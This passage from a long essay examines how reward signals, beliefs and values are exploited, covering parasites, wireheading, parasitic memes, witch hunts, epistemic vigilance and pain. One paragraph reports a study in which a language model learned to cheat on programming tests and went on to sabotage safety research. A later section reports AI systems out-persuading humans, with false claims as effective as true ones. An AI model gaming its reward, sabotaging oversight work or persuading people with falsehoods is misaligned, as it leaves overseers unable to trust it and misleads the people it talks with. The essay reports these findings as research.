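This benefits the parasite only if it leads cats to catch more infected animals. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, call that plausible. A field study, *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, found the parasite in 11.1% of water voles that cats had killed and in none that people had trapped. But the trapped voles came from different places and times, so local differences in infection could explain the result. Infected voles might also be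 easier to catch because illness slows them down.

The review *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* concludes that infection with the parasite almost certainly changes rodents' behaviour. Whether it makes them specifically attracted to cats is still uncertain. A general loss of fear would be less specific but would still help the parasite wherever cats do much of the hunting.

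### Why overrating is worse than underrating

The warbler overvalues a cuckoo, the rat overvalues a lever, and the infected rat is too willing to approach a cat. Other animals benefit from being undervalued. A harmless hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's, and a bird that avoids it misses only a small meal that is easily replaced.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020) that, in general, a reward signal does little harm when it is too low but can be catastrophic when it is too high. When the signal underrates an action, the agent does something else, but it seeks out actions that the signal overrates. A missing penalty has the same effect as overrating, because the agent will use any way of doing harm that brings no penalty.

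Suppose an animal can take any of 100 actions, whose real values are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. It always takes the action with the highest reward, so if every reward is accurate, it gets a real value of 99 each time.

Now suppose a fault makes one action, picked at random, give no reward. In 99 cases out of 100, the animal would not have taken that action anyway. In the remaining case, the fault affects the best action, and the animal takes the next best, worth 98 instead of 99. The average loss is 0.01.

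Now suppose the faulty signal gives the worthless action a reward of 150. The animal always takes that action and loses 99 each time. Even if the fault raises the reward of a random action to 150, the average loss is 49.5, nearly 5,000 times the loss from underrating. Overrating also does more harm when the error is small. The average loss is 0.45 when a random action is overrated by 10, compared with still only 0.01 when it is underrated by 10.

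Even an error that is very rare at first can be exploited, because the animal's search for reward leads it there. John and colleagues describe the same process in institutions as well as brains and call it proxy failure. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails to reduce the number of rats, but people cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money. In their account, the pressure towards failure arises only when feedback depends on the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal. Nobody has to cheat on purpose, since in the brain reward strengthens whatever pattern of activity produced more of it.

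In the discussion below *Hedonic asymmetries*, one reader tried to reverse the argument by claiming that underrating would be the catastrophe, since an agent might give up something very good to avoid a penalty. Someone pointed out in reply that this assumes overrating a few actions does little harm, but an agent will seek out those actions, however few they are, and miss better ones. The first reader also pointed out that adding the same amount to every reward should change nothing for an agent that always picks the highest. That is true in the example, where only the order of the rewards matters.

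A stronger objection from the discussion is that the result depends on how good outcomes are distributed. If there is only one way to succeed, overrating and underrating actions are both harmful. Suppose one action is worth 99 and the other 99 actions are worth nothing. Underrating a random action now loses 0.99 on average, and underrating the one good action can lose as much as overrating ever could. If there are many small gains and a few big ones, an agent that is too easily put off will also miss the big ones. Christiano had partly allowed for this by assuming that the underrated action isn't the only way to a good outcome.

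That condition helps explain why warblers are so easy to fool. Feeding the chick in the nest may be a parent's only way to have descendants that year. A warbler that distrusted fast-calling chicks might starve its own brood, a much greater loss than a bird suffers by leaving a hoverfly uneaten.

### Boredom and other defences

If overrating is the more dangerous error, selection should favour animals that don't stay with one source of reward for too long. Christiano suggests that this is why people get bored. Suppose that in the invented example, boredom removes the reward from any action the animal has taken in its last nine choices, so it has to rotate among ten actions. With accurate signals, it takes those worth 90 to 99, which average 94.5, or 4.5 less than the best action. If the worthless action falsely gives a reward of 150, the animal takes that one and the best nine others, for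 an average of 85.5. It then loses 13.5 per choice, whereas without boredom it would take the worthless action every time and lose 99.

Let p be the probability that such a fault exists. The animal does better with boredom when

99p > 4.5(1 − p) + 13.5p

which holds when p is more than 5%. Boredom is therefore a kind of insurance, and it is cheap only where there are other good things to do.

Satiation, the loss of appetite for something one has had enough of, also has a simpler explanation. Tomasik points out that each extra unit of a resource usually adds less to fitness than the last, so it should also bring less reward. Without some such limit, he says, an agent could keep exploiting a single source until it died of exhaustion or thirst, as the rats with electrodes nearly did.

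Another reader of *Hedonic asymmetries* proposed hedonic adaptation, the habituation that Rayo and Becker modelled, as a further defence, because a reward that is always too high would stop seeming special. But adaptation helps only if it specifically reduces the reward from the faulty source. If it reduces every reward by the same amount, the worthless action is still the most attractive. Adaptation might protect an animal from a slightly overrated fruit, but it can worsen drug addiction, because reduced sensitivity to dopamine makes food and company less attractive while the drug still acts on dopamine directly.

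A weaker reward is also safer. John and colleagues report that economists who model pay have repeatedly found that the more easily workers can distort a measure of performance, the less their pay should depend on it. By the same reasoning, selection should make easily faked pleasures mild.

Christiano adds that people dislike pleasures that seem meaningless, which would steer them away from tricks that produce only a feeling. Not everyone in the discussion shares this dislike. One reader thought joy without variety just as good as joy with it. Another suggested that joy seems to need meaning only because the two went together throughout our evolution. These replies don't refute Christiano, whose claim is about why the dislike evolved, not whether it is wise. A third reader pointed out that people still spend many evenings watching television alone, despite whatever defences they have.

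### When selection closes a loophole

Boredom works against reward loopholes that an organism's ancestors never encountered. Selection can also remove specific loopholes. Tomasik says that if a drug is common enough in the environment, selection will eventually favour organisms that don't find it very rewarding.

How quickly a population evolves resistance to a drug depends on how many individuals encounter it. Suppose that a drug reduces the number of offspring by a tenth in anyone who encounters it, and that 1% of the population has a gene that makes the drug unrewarding. If half the population encounters the drug, the gene gives an average advantage of about 5% and reaches half the population in about 90 generations. If one individual in a thousand encounters it, the advantage is 0.01% and reaching half the population takes about 46,000 generations. In a small population, chance could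 easily eliminate the gene first.

Ainslie thinks evolution is "probably" correcting the weakness that drugs exploit, but says that any such correction takes generations. His possible example is a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some human populations. This is suggestive, though the gene could also have spread for some other reason.

Some flaws in reward signals can still be exploited after a very long time, so Christiano seems to go too far in describing the history of animal life as a contest in which evolution has fixed every flaw that animals found. One reason these flaws persist is that the exploiter may be evolving too. Rotting fruit stays much the same while the animals that eat it become more resistant to alcohol, but a cuckoo can evolve a call that better exploits its hosts.

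John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a proxy treadmill, and their clearest example comes from pregnancy. Mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign that an early embryo was healthy. Embryos evolved to produce an imitation of it, and mothers' bodies evolved to require more. Human embryos now produce enormous amounts of the imitation, but neither side has won.

Christiano expects the existing defences to be imperfect. They only had to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes, and people today are much better at looking for them.

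### Why some agents refuse to wirehead

Most animals never look for a way to fake their own rewards because, as Tomasik says, they are too simple to know how. They can still find one by accident. He compares them to a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. An agent that understood its own rewards could fake them on purpose, and whether it would depends on how it judges its plans.

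Suppose an agent stores figs and has an internal counter that shows how many there are. It can spend the day gathering 50 figs, or it can rewrite the counter to show 1,000 and gather none. If it judges each plan by the reward it will later register, it will rewrite the counter, because 1,000 is more than 50. If it judges by how many figs there will really be, which is what it values now, it will gather figs. Like the parent who refuses the experience machine, it can reject rewriting the counter even though it foresees that it would be satisfied afterwards.

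Protection from this kind of exploitation requires a present desire about the world as well as a habit of judging plans by present desires. Tomasik describes the difference, crudely as he says, as whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it, but evaluating it beforehand isn't quite enough. Tom can judge a blissful drug in advance by his present values and still choose it, because what he values now is his own future pleasure. Ruth refuses a drug that would make her happy and indifferent to her baby, for the same reason that she refuses the earplugs.

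Judging by present values also requires foresight. Tomasik allows that an agent might alter its goals by accident, without realising what a change would do. Someone who tries heroin out of curiosity may be making that mistake, since the first dose begins to train a new desire that the person never chose to have. The method also protects only what the agent values at the moment of choice, and those values may not last, as with Ainslie's temporary preferences. A drinker who judges by present values will decide on Monday to refuse Friday's drink, then take it when Friday comes.

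Engineers who train artificial agents by reward need to know which kind they will get. Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become an agent's goal, because reward in training strengthens the computations that led to it. A program rewarded for clearing rubbish might come to want the rubbish cleared, and would then have no reason to seize control of its reward, much as Ruth has no reason to want the drug. A 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gives this some support. They trained a language model on programming tasks where it could earn reward by cheating on the tests, and it went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Since cheating earned reward in both cases, the reward alone can't explain what the model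 came to pursue. But both versions learned to get a high score without doing the task, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained agent will leave its reward alone.

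## How beliefs and learned values are exploited

The agent that values figs has no reason to rewrite its counter, so anyone who wants it to stop gathering has to change what it believes or what it wants. Ruth can be manipulated in the same ways, because she judges how her baby is doing largely from what she knows and what other people tell her.

### Three ways to mislead a parent

Suppose the baby has a fever. A neighbour who sells herbal drops tells Ruth that the baby is only teething and that his drops will help, so she buys them and doesn't call a doctor. He has given her a false belief, but she still wants the baby to be well. The lie depends on that, since a parent who didn't care would not buy the drops. If a nurse shows her that the baby has an ear infection, she will throw the drops away.

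Now suppose that Ruth joins a religious community whose leader forbids doctors, and its members teach her to value obedience to him for its own sake. She may know that the baby has an infection a doctor could treat. The nurse's facts no longer help, because Ruth has a new ultimate value that outweighs the old one.

A false belief can also lead to a new value. The leader might first persuade Ruth that obedience keeps children healthy, so that she obeys only for the baby's sake. If she obeys for years and people praise her for it, her desire to obey may outlast the belief, as the teenage runner's desire did in Stich's example. When she later learns that the community's children are sicker than other children, she may want to obey anyway.

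Ruth can also deceive herself without anyone lying to her. If she suspects that the baby is losing weight and can't bear the thought, she may stop weighing it and talk only to friends who tell her it looks fine. A manipulator can exploit this by offering the reassurance she wants.

Lies work on Tom as well as Ruth, but Tom also has a reason to deceive himself. He wants his distress to end, and believing that the baby is well would end it even if the belief were false. Ruth's concern for the baby gives her no such reason, because the baby would still be losing weight whatever she believed. Real parents often want the child to be well and also dread bad news, so they too can be tempted to deceive themselves.

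### Ideas that spread at their holders' expense

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that ideas and practices spread between minds somewhat as genes spread between bodies, and he called them memes. A meme that people readily pass on will become common even if it does them no good. According to Hofhuis and Boudry's *'Viral' Hunts?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others embraced the idea in the 1990s, but most later researchers on cultural evolution have kept their distance from it.

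In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich described humans as hosts for genes and memes, and proposed a programme of self-improvement in which people resist both by examining their own desires. In the discussion below *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, one reader objected that a person's desires themselves come from genes, memes, germs, chance and other people's manipulation, so it isn't clear who would be rebelling. Another replied that people also learn values from their own experience, and that these come from neither genes nor memes. Values learned through reward are an example.

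Under a strict definition, a meme is parasitic only if people acquire it from one another, it lowers their inclusive fitness, and whatever does the damage also helps the meme spread. The last condition excludes practices that spread despite the damage they do. In *Parasites of the mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis also reject the looser view that any biologically harmful piece of culture is a parasite, but they judge harm by people's interests, which can differ from their fitness. For example, a couple who use contraception because they want two children instead of six lower their fitness but get what they want.

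Religious celibacy is a less clear case of exploitation than it looks. Priests teach it to novices, and a priest with no family has more time for teaching, but inclusive fitness also counts relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a nephew or niece carries a quarter, so a monk who gives up two children breaks even if his siblings raise four more than they otherwise would have (2 × ½ = 4 × ¼). In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues reported that in a Buddhist population in western China, men with a monk brother had more children, and grandparents with a monk son had more grandchildren.

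Their model also showed that it matters whether the monk or his parents decide. Suppose the monk gives up two children and his siblings raise three extra. His parents lose two grandchildren and gain three, but if each child is weighted by its relatedness to the monk, he loses 1 and gains only 0.75. Celibacy then lowers the monk's fitness but spreads because it raises his parents' fitness, so it is not a parasitic meme. It might still be one where celibates' families gain nothing.

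Chain letters fail the definition for a different reason, which is that they would hardly affect anyone's fitness. Suppose a letter asks each reader to send out five copies and threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't. If 30% of readers obey, each letter produces 1.5 more on average, and after ten rounds there are about 58 for every original. If only 10% obey a version without the threat, each letter produces half a letter on average, and that version soon dies out. Threats will therefore become common in chain letters even if nobody realises they are effective. But a reader who obeys loses only some postage and an hour of copying.

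### The European witch persecutions

Between about 1430 and 1750, European courts and communities put tens of thousands of people to death for witchcraft. Hofhuis and Boudry trace the persecutions to older fears about the Devil, women and harmful magic, which gradually combined into a single set of beliefs. Witches were believed to have made a pact with the Devil and to fly by night to large gatherings called sabbats, so each was assumed to know many others, some in distant towns. Because the crime was considered secret and exceptionally dangerous, judges could use torture to get names.

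This system produced new suspects so effectively that the anthropologist Marvin Harris called it "too well designed". He thought the rich had encouraged it to turn the anger of the poor against witches. Other scholars suspected the clergy, city elites, men in general or people who wanted the victims' money. Hofhuis and Boudry reject all of these as general explanations. The records show people who were truly afraid, and the hunts were too erratic to serve a plan. About a quarter of the victims were men. Trials were expensive, and the victims' property rarely went to the persecutors.

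Their own explanation is that different versions of the beliefs competed, and those that happened to cause bigger hunts became better known. The main example is Trier, a German city where a panic broke out around 1590 after years of terrible weather. Inquisitors had previously been content if a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in the Trier region named 60. The authorities burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself.

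News sheets and sermons carried the story across Germany, and a bishop who had taken part wrote an influential manual. Later hunts in cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg adopted Trier's unusual features, including huge sabbats, testimony from children and low standards of proof. In Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to imagine a nearby dance with a few witches. Trials there seldom led to more than a few executions and gave people elsewhere little to imitate.

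The number of people each suspect names can determine whether a hunt dies out or grows. Suppose, for illustration, that officials arrest and torture 4% of those named. If each suspect names 20 people, each arrest leads to 0.8 more on average, and a chain starting with one suspect ends after about five arrests. If each names 60, each arrest leads to 2.4 more, and the hunt grows until somebody stops it or nobody is left to accuse.

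Belief in the sabbat could help witch hunts spread without anyone understanding how. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches*, a notorious book urging others to hunt witches as he did. It barely mentions the sabbat, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that Kramer didn't realise how much the sabbat would help his cause. They also think the later decline in persecutions resembles a population becoming immune to a disease, since the worst hunts provoked better criticism of the trials, and persecutions tended to become milder from the 1630s.

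Hofhuis and Boudry consider two other evolutionary explanations. One is that witch-hunting communities did better than their rivals, but large hunts seldom happened twice in the same place and left towns weaker. The other is that the beliefs spread by chance, which they dismiss because the beliefs were so well suited to producing hunts. Their reason for dismissing chance is less convincing, because a historian who already knows which beliefs spread can usually find features that seem to have helped. A better test would be to record what people in many towns believed before any trials began, and then see whether those beliefs predicted the size of the hunts.

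The persecutions clearly meet the first condition for a parasitic meme and probably the third. The evidence on fitness is indirect, because Hofhuis and Boudry describe deaths, fear and broken communities but don't compare how many surviving children believers and sceptics had. An accuser who escaped suspicion may have lost no fitness, and executing a widow past childbearing age would have affected fitness less than executing a young mother. The beliefs probably lowered the average fitness of people in a town like Trier, where almost anyone could become a suspect, but nobody has measured the effect.

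### Objections to the theory of memes

Critics often argue that people don't copy ideas faithfully enough for anything like natural selection to work. If each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving a story, only about 12% of versions will be unchanged after 20 retellings, whereas genes pass through thousands of generations with few changes. Witch beliefs were partly protected from this because inquisitors took their questions from manuals and tortured suspects until they gave the expected answers, which then went into new manuals.

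Selection needs only versions that differ, resemble the versions they came from, and spread at different rates because of their differences. It can work without replicators, although Gil-White describes memeticists as reasoning that every Darwinian process needs them because genes are replicators. But the looser the copying, the more the result has to be explained by the people doing the copying. For example, if villagers everywhere turn a vague rumour into the same frightening story, the story is stable because people have similar fears.

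The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that people take up ideas for their own purposes, and she saw no reason to think that this would systematically produce ideas whose purposes differ from those of people or their genes. The philosopher Mary Midgley made a similar criticism about witch-hunts, which she thought we could understand only by looking at human intentions.

In *Comment on Boudry*, Dennett (2018) answers Millikan with the example of the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The fluke understands nothing, but evolution has shaped it to exploit the ant, and Dennett sees no reason why an idea couldn't evolve in the same way. He also accepts that thinking about memes often does little to explain modern culture, and that a separate science of memes isn't necessary.

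Midgley is right that the fears of people in Trier explain why they hunted witches, but those fears don't explain why they had heard of sabbats with hundreds of guests rather than a small dance. To explain that, we need to know which earlier versions of the sabbat story had spread, and why. Hofhuis and Boudry can therefore accept everything Midgley says about motives. But when people adopt an idea because they can see that it works, their reasons explain both its content and its success, and calling it a meme adds nothing to the explanation.

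Another problem for the theory is that people who call an idea parasitic rarely test whether it does harm by leaving anyone with fewer descendants. The Chinese study of monks shows that researchers can test this, and that the result can contradict what people had assumed.

### How people guard against being misled

If other people could easily give us false beliefs, it would be dangerous to listen to them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans therefore evolved mental mechanisms for assessing what others tell them. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also watch where they are going, usually without noticing. In their view, this vigilance makes it safe to trust people.

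The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that people start by believing what they hear. He gave participants invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. When he distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no such automatic belief.

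On their account, being vigilant towards a speaker means judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Even three-year-olds prefer information from people who have been accurate and kind, and children become much more selective at about four. But adults are poor at detecting lies from a person's behaviour, even with training or when the liar is a three-year-old. So Ruth probably can't tell from her neighbour's face that he is lying about the drops. She would do better to remember that he has no medical training and makes money from the sale.

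She can also check what he says against what she already believes. If she knows that teething doesn't cause a high fever, she has to give up either that belief or some of her trust in the neighbour. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. When a listener still has doubts, the speaker can give reasons, and the listener can judge whether they support the conclusion. This lets an honest nurse persuade a mother who doesn't know her. But a dishonest speaker can also use reasons to mislead her, since a set of true but carefully chosen facts can support a false conclusion.

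Checking new claims against old beliefs helps little if the old beliefs are false. Someone in Trier who doubted the rumours would have found that the rumours fitted what everyone believed about the Devil, that learned men endorsed them and that the suspects had confessed. Sperber and colleagues point out that people mostly look for reasons that support their own views, which works well when others disagree with them but can lead to fanaticism when everyone in a group agrees.

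### Whether mass persuasion works

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since defended a stronger claim. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews evidence from psychology and social science and concludes that people are not strongly gullible. In a later book, he argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders fail. In a review of that book for UnHerd, Harkness (2020) reports two of his examples, that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches did not win over most people, and that even vocal flat-earthers keep that belief apart from the rest of their lives.

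The second example matters for parasitic memes because a false belief does little harm if its holder never acts on it. A mother who says the earth is flat but still catches her flights loses very little. If she believes doctors are dangerous and keeps her sick child away from them, the child could die.

Mass persuasion can also do a lot of damage even when it fails to convince most people. A campaign that reaches 10 million people and convinces only 1% of them still gains 100,000 new believers. Mercier acknowledges that people sometimes accept false confessions and spread wild rumours. According to Harkness, he suggests that our instincts about whom to trust evolved among people who knew each other for years, and so may serve us badly with distant experts and institutions. A reviewer on the website Traditions of Conflict accepts that people resist new ideas by default but argues that Mercier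 underestimates how well self-interested deception can work.

### Persuasion by artificial intelligence

Unlike a broadcast, a conversation can adapt to each person and answer objections, and AI systems can now hold a great many conversations at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested whether such systems persuade better than skilled humans. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

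| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Coaching that included practice against the AI did not clearly improve the debaters. Limiting the AI to messages as short and as slow as theirs removed its lead, and reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

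False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is awkward for the theory of vigilance. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the proportion of the partner's claims that were false. The theory doesn't require people to spot every error, and few could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. But if people can't check claims as fast as they hear them, someone who produces claims quickly has an advantage whether or not the claims are true.

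In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The donations show that the AI changed what people did with real money, which is better evidence than a rating on a scale. But they don't show that it changed anyone's ultimate values. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Someone who already wanted children to be safe could give more because she now believed that 50 pence would help, without any change in her values. Others may have given to please their conversation partner or to feel generous. To detect a new value, researchers could later tell donors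 that the charity wastes its money and see whether they look for another way to help children.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave. So a single ten-minute conversation probably didn't give many people a strong, lasting desire to help this charity. We can infer little from this about what years of conversation might do, which the leader of Ruth's community can have with its members.

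### Deceiving oneself

Nobody can adopt a comforting belief at will. Tomasik gives the example that most people can't make themselves believe somebody loves them, however much they would enjoy believing it. His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs in the connections between neurons, and its centres of deliberate control have no wiring that would let them reset those connections.

People can still end up with a comforting belief, such as belief in heaven, by accident and then avoid examining it. Tomasik adds that people who perform a superstitious ritual feel rewarded because they think their prospects have improved.

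People can also deliberately change their own beliefs by indirect means. Tomasik imagines someone who joins a cult because they expect its members to convince them, and someone who turns to a favourite partisan news source to have a troubling report debunked. Since neither can choose a belief directly, they choose what they will hear. Vigilance helps less here because they are looking for reassurance, and the people who provide it may be sincere.

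A person can mislead herself by choosing sources who will reassure her, but only if she forgets how she chose them. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that her baby is healthy, and three friends tell her the baby looks fine. She treats each reassurance as twice as likely if the baby is healthy as if it is ill. Her odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, so she is now about 95% sure. But if she picked these friends because they always say that babies look fine, their answers gave her no evidence, and she should still put the chance at 70%.

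A false belief, even a self-deception, could in principle help the person who holds it. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether natural selection has ever favoured false beliefs because they were useful. They set aside false beliefs caused by brain damage and the ordinary mistakes of a system that works well enough most of the time. They found most of the remaining candidates unconvincing.

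For example, parents can be cautious about illness without overestimating the danger, so evolution need not favour overestimation just because missing an illness is much worse than worrying about nothing. Suppose that missing a serious infection is 100 times as bad as calling a doctor. Ruth should then call whenever the chance of infection is above 1%. If the chance is 5%, she should call even though she correctly believes that the baby is probably fine.

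McKay and Dennett also discussed the possibility that a person's standards of evidence give way under extreme stress to protect the mind, as a fuse blows to protect a circuit. A bereaved person might be better off believing a comforting falsehood for a time. They regarded this idea as speculative.

They accepted only one candidate, positive illusions, which are mildly inflated beliefs about one's abilities, future and control over events. Parents tend to hold similar beliefs about their children. A mother who thinks her baby is unusually bright may put more effort into looking after it, and a patient who overestimates his chances may take better care of himself. Flatterers can exploit these illusions, since people are slow to question praise that agrees with what they already think. It is clearer that the illusions exist than that they improve fitness. Much of the evidence links optimism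 to better health, but being healthy can also make people optimistic.

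## Why pain is hard to override, and how far belief can change it

The leader of Ruth's community may convince her that doctors are wicked, but he will find it much harder to convince her that a scald doesn't hurt. If he tells her to hold her hand in hot water as a penance, she may obey, but it will still hurt. Her pain seems to be encapsulated, meaning that her beliefs don't change it, just as a diet drink still tastes sweet to someone who knows it contains no sugar. If so, this may be useful to her, because others can't exploit her by arguing the pain away.

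### The protection argument

The idea that hard-wired signals protect an animal from manipulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other individuals can gain by changing what an animal values.
2. They can influence its beliefs through what they tell it, show it or hide from it.
3. They can't use those beliefs to change signals that its genes have fixed.
4. Selection therefore favours keeping some valuation out of the reach of belief.

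Geoffrey Miller, who criticised Turner for giving genes too small a role, has what he calls a hunch that much of the reward circuitry that tracks important opportunities and dangers resists manipulation by information from the environment. One of his reasons is that other individuals would exploit any means of rewiring what we want.

The neighbour who sells Ruth herbal drops is an example of the first two premises, and so is anyone who passes on a parasitic meme. The third premise applies only to persuasion, because drugs that bypass the senses can change the signals directly.

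Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because isolating pain from belief blocks the influence of true beliefs as well as false ones. A vaccination hurts Ruth although she knows it is good for her, and she would be better off if that knowledge could stop the pain. Selection should favour isolation only where false beliefs would do more harm than true beliefs would do good. False beliefs can come from manipulators, but people also form many by mistake.

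### A check on bad plans

The essayist Gwern Branwen bases an account of pain on those unaided mistakes. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he compares an animal to a company that steers by forecasts and internal targets, which give it quick, detailed feedback but can be wrong. Bankruptcy gives hardly any detail and may come decades late, but it happens regardless of what the company forecast. An animal's brain likewise learns and plans quickly but can be wrong, while death and failure to reproduce test it slowly but reliably.

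Gwern thinks pain brings something like the slow test into a single lifetime. The condition of an animal's skin, muscles and joints is evidence of how well its plans work, whatever the animal believes. If the animal plans badly, injuries build up, and the pain pushes it to change its plans.

He contrasts this with a nervous system that the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined in 2005, in which whatever an agent judged best would feel good, even running across burning sand to reach water. Suppose the water is worth 20 to the runner and the burns are worth −5, so the trip seems worth 15. If there is no water, the trip is worth −5. An ordinary runner's feet hurt throughout, giving it a reason to reconsider, but Morsella's runner enjoys every step until it discovers the mistake in some other way.

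Pain is a proxy, so Gwern's term "ground truth" is a little too strong. Pain can persist for years after an injury has healed, or be absent in the early stages of a fatal disease. But an imperfect check is still useful if its errors are independent of the errors it is checking. Suppose Ruth's judgement misses one danger in ten and her sense of pain also misses one in ten. If the errors are independent, she misses only one danger in a hundred, whereas she would still miss one in ten if her pain simply followed her judgement.

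On this account, pain has to be unpleasant as well as informative. Gwern cites patients who received morphine after their pain had begun and said it was as intense as ever, but they no longer minded it. People with pain asymbolia, a lasting condition of this sort, can injure themselves severely even though they feel the sensation of pain, so the sensation alone can't be what protects everyone else.

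People can still override pain sometimes. They put up with needles and hard exercise, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. Ruth can decide to bear a pain, though she can't decide to stop feeling it. If the benefit she expected never arrives, the pain still counts against her plan.

### People who cannot feel pain

If knowledge could protect people from harm as well as pain does, people who were born unable to feel pain but understood the dangers should be about as healthy as anyone else. Doctors have described many people with this condition, though not all of the cases are a fair test of this idea.

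Many of the worst injuries in people born unable to feel pain happen when they are small children. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people who had all injured themselves repeatedly. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken arms and legs. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy whose family discovered his condition when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face and body without seeming to hurt him. A toddler knows very little about burns, so these cases don't show whether knowledge would have been enough to prevent the injuries.

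A British girl described in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* is a better test because adults could reason with her. At six months she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the wounds. By the age of five she had learned not to. But when she was four she broke a bone in her foot, and doctors mistook the fracture for a skin infection because the foot was red and she showed no pain. Weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. Adults could teach her to stop biting because they could see the habit, but without signs of pain they had no reason to suspect a fracture.

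Adults have the same difficulty. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who went to hospital with a swollen but painless finger that turned out to be broken. Six weeks later she reported a swollen foot, which had three broken bones. She had noticed the swelling and acted on it, but swelling is a late sign and easy to dismiss. Gwern describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose mutations greatly reduce pain. She regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework, and she left a damaged hip untreated until it was almost too late.

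Pain may also need to last. Members of the Marsili family, who have a different mutation, feel pain normally but only for a moment. According to Gwern, they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain, but still have many scars and broken bones. A brief pain is enough to make someone pull away from a stove, but it won't keep them off a broken ankle for six weeks.

Case reports probably exaggerate the danger, because someone who feels no pain and stays well has little reason to see a doctor. Some forms also have other harmful effects. In one, patients can hardly sweat. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in earlier studies nearly 20% of children with this form died before the age of three, but overheating can kill them as well as injury. It adds that survival has improved with early diagnosis and close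 supervision, so other people's knowledge can make up for some of the missing pain if somebody is always watching.

Curiosity is a further risk for people who cannot feel pain. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of these patients' wounds to it. Gwern suggested that an urge to explore would be dangerous without pain, because few things are as novel as the effects of injuring yourself.

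### Paul Brand's artificial warnings

The surgeon Paul Brand spent much of his career trying to give people with leprosy a substitute for pain. The disease destroys the nerves that carry sensation from the hands and feet. Brand saw patients walk on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching, and he concluded that they were losing their fingers and toes to injuries they couldn't feel. Most people had believed that the disease itself made flesh rot and fall off, according to Hektoen International (2017). As a partial substitute for pain, Brand had his patients inspect their numb limbs every day and trace each new wound to its cause.

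The first patient in *Pain* (Brand, 1993) is Tanya, a four-year-old girl born unable to feel pain. By 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. She had refused to wear proper shoes, and because standing never became uncomfortable, she didn't shift her weight. Most people do this all day without thinking, and it would be exhausting to do deliberately.

At a leprosy hospital in Louisiana, Brand and a team of engineers tried to build an artificial pain system with pressure and heat sensors in gloves and socks. The first versions warned the patient through a hearing aid, and others used lights. Patients understood the signals but often carried on anyway, because finishing the job had an immediate benefit and the injury would come later.

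The team then replaced the warning with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. Patients who wanted to do something dangerous switched the system off, did it, and switched the system on again. Brand gave up the project after concluding that a warning had to compel people as well as inform them, and that it had to be out of their control.

The two versions failed for different reasons. The buzzer gave information but wasn't unpleasant. The shock was unpleasant enough, but unlike real pain it had a switch, so the patient could stop it without removing the danger, as Tom could with his earplugs.

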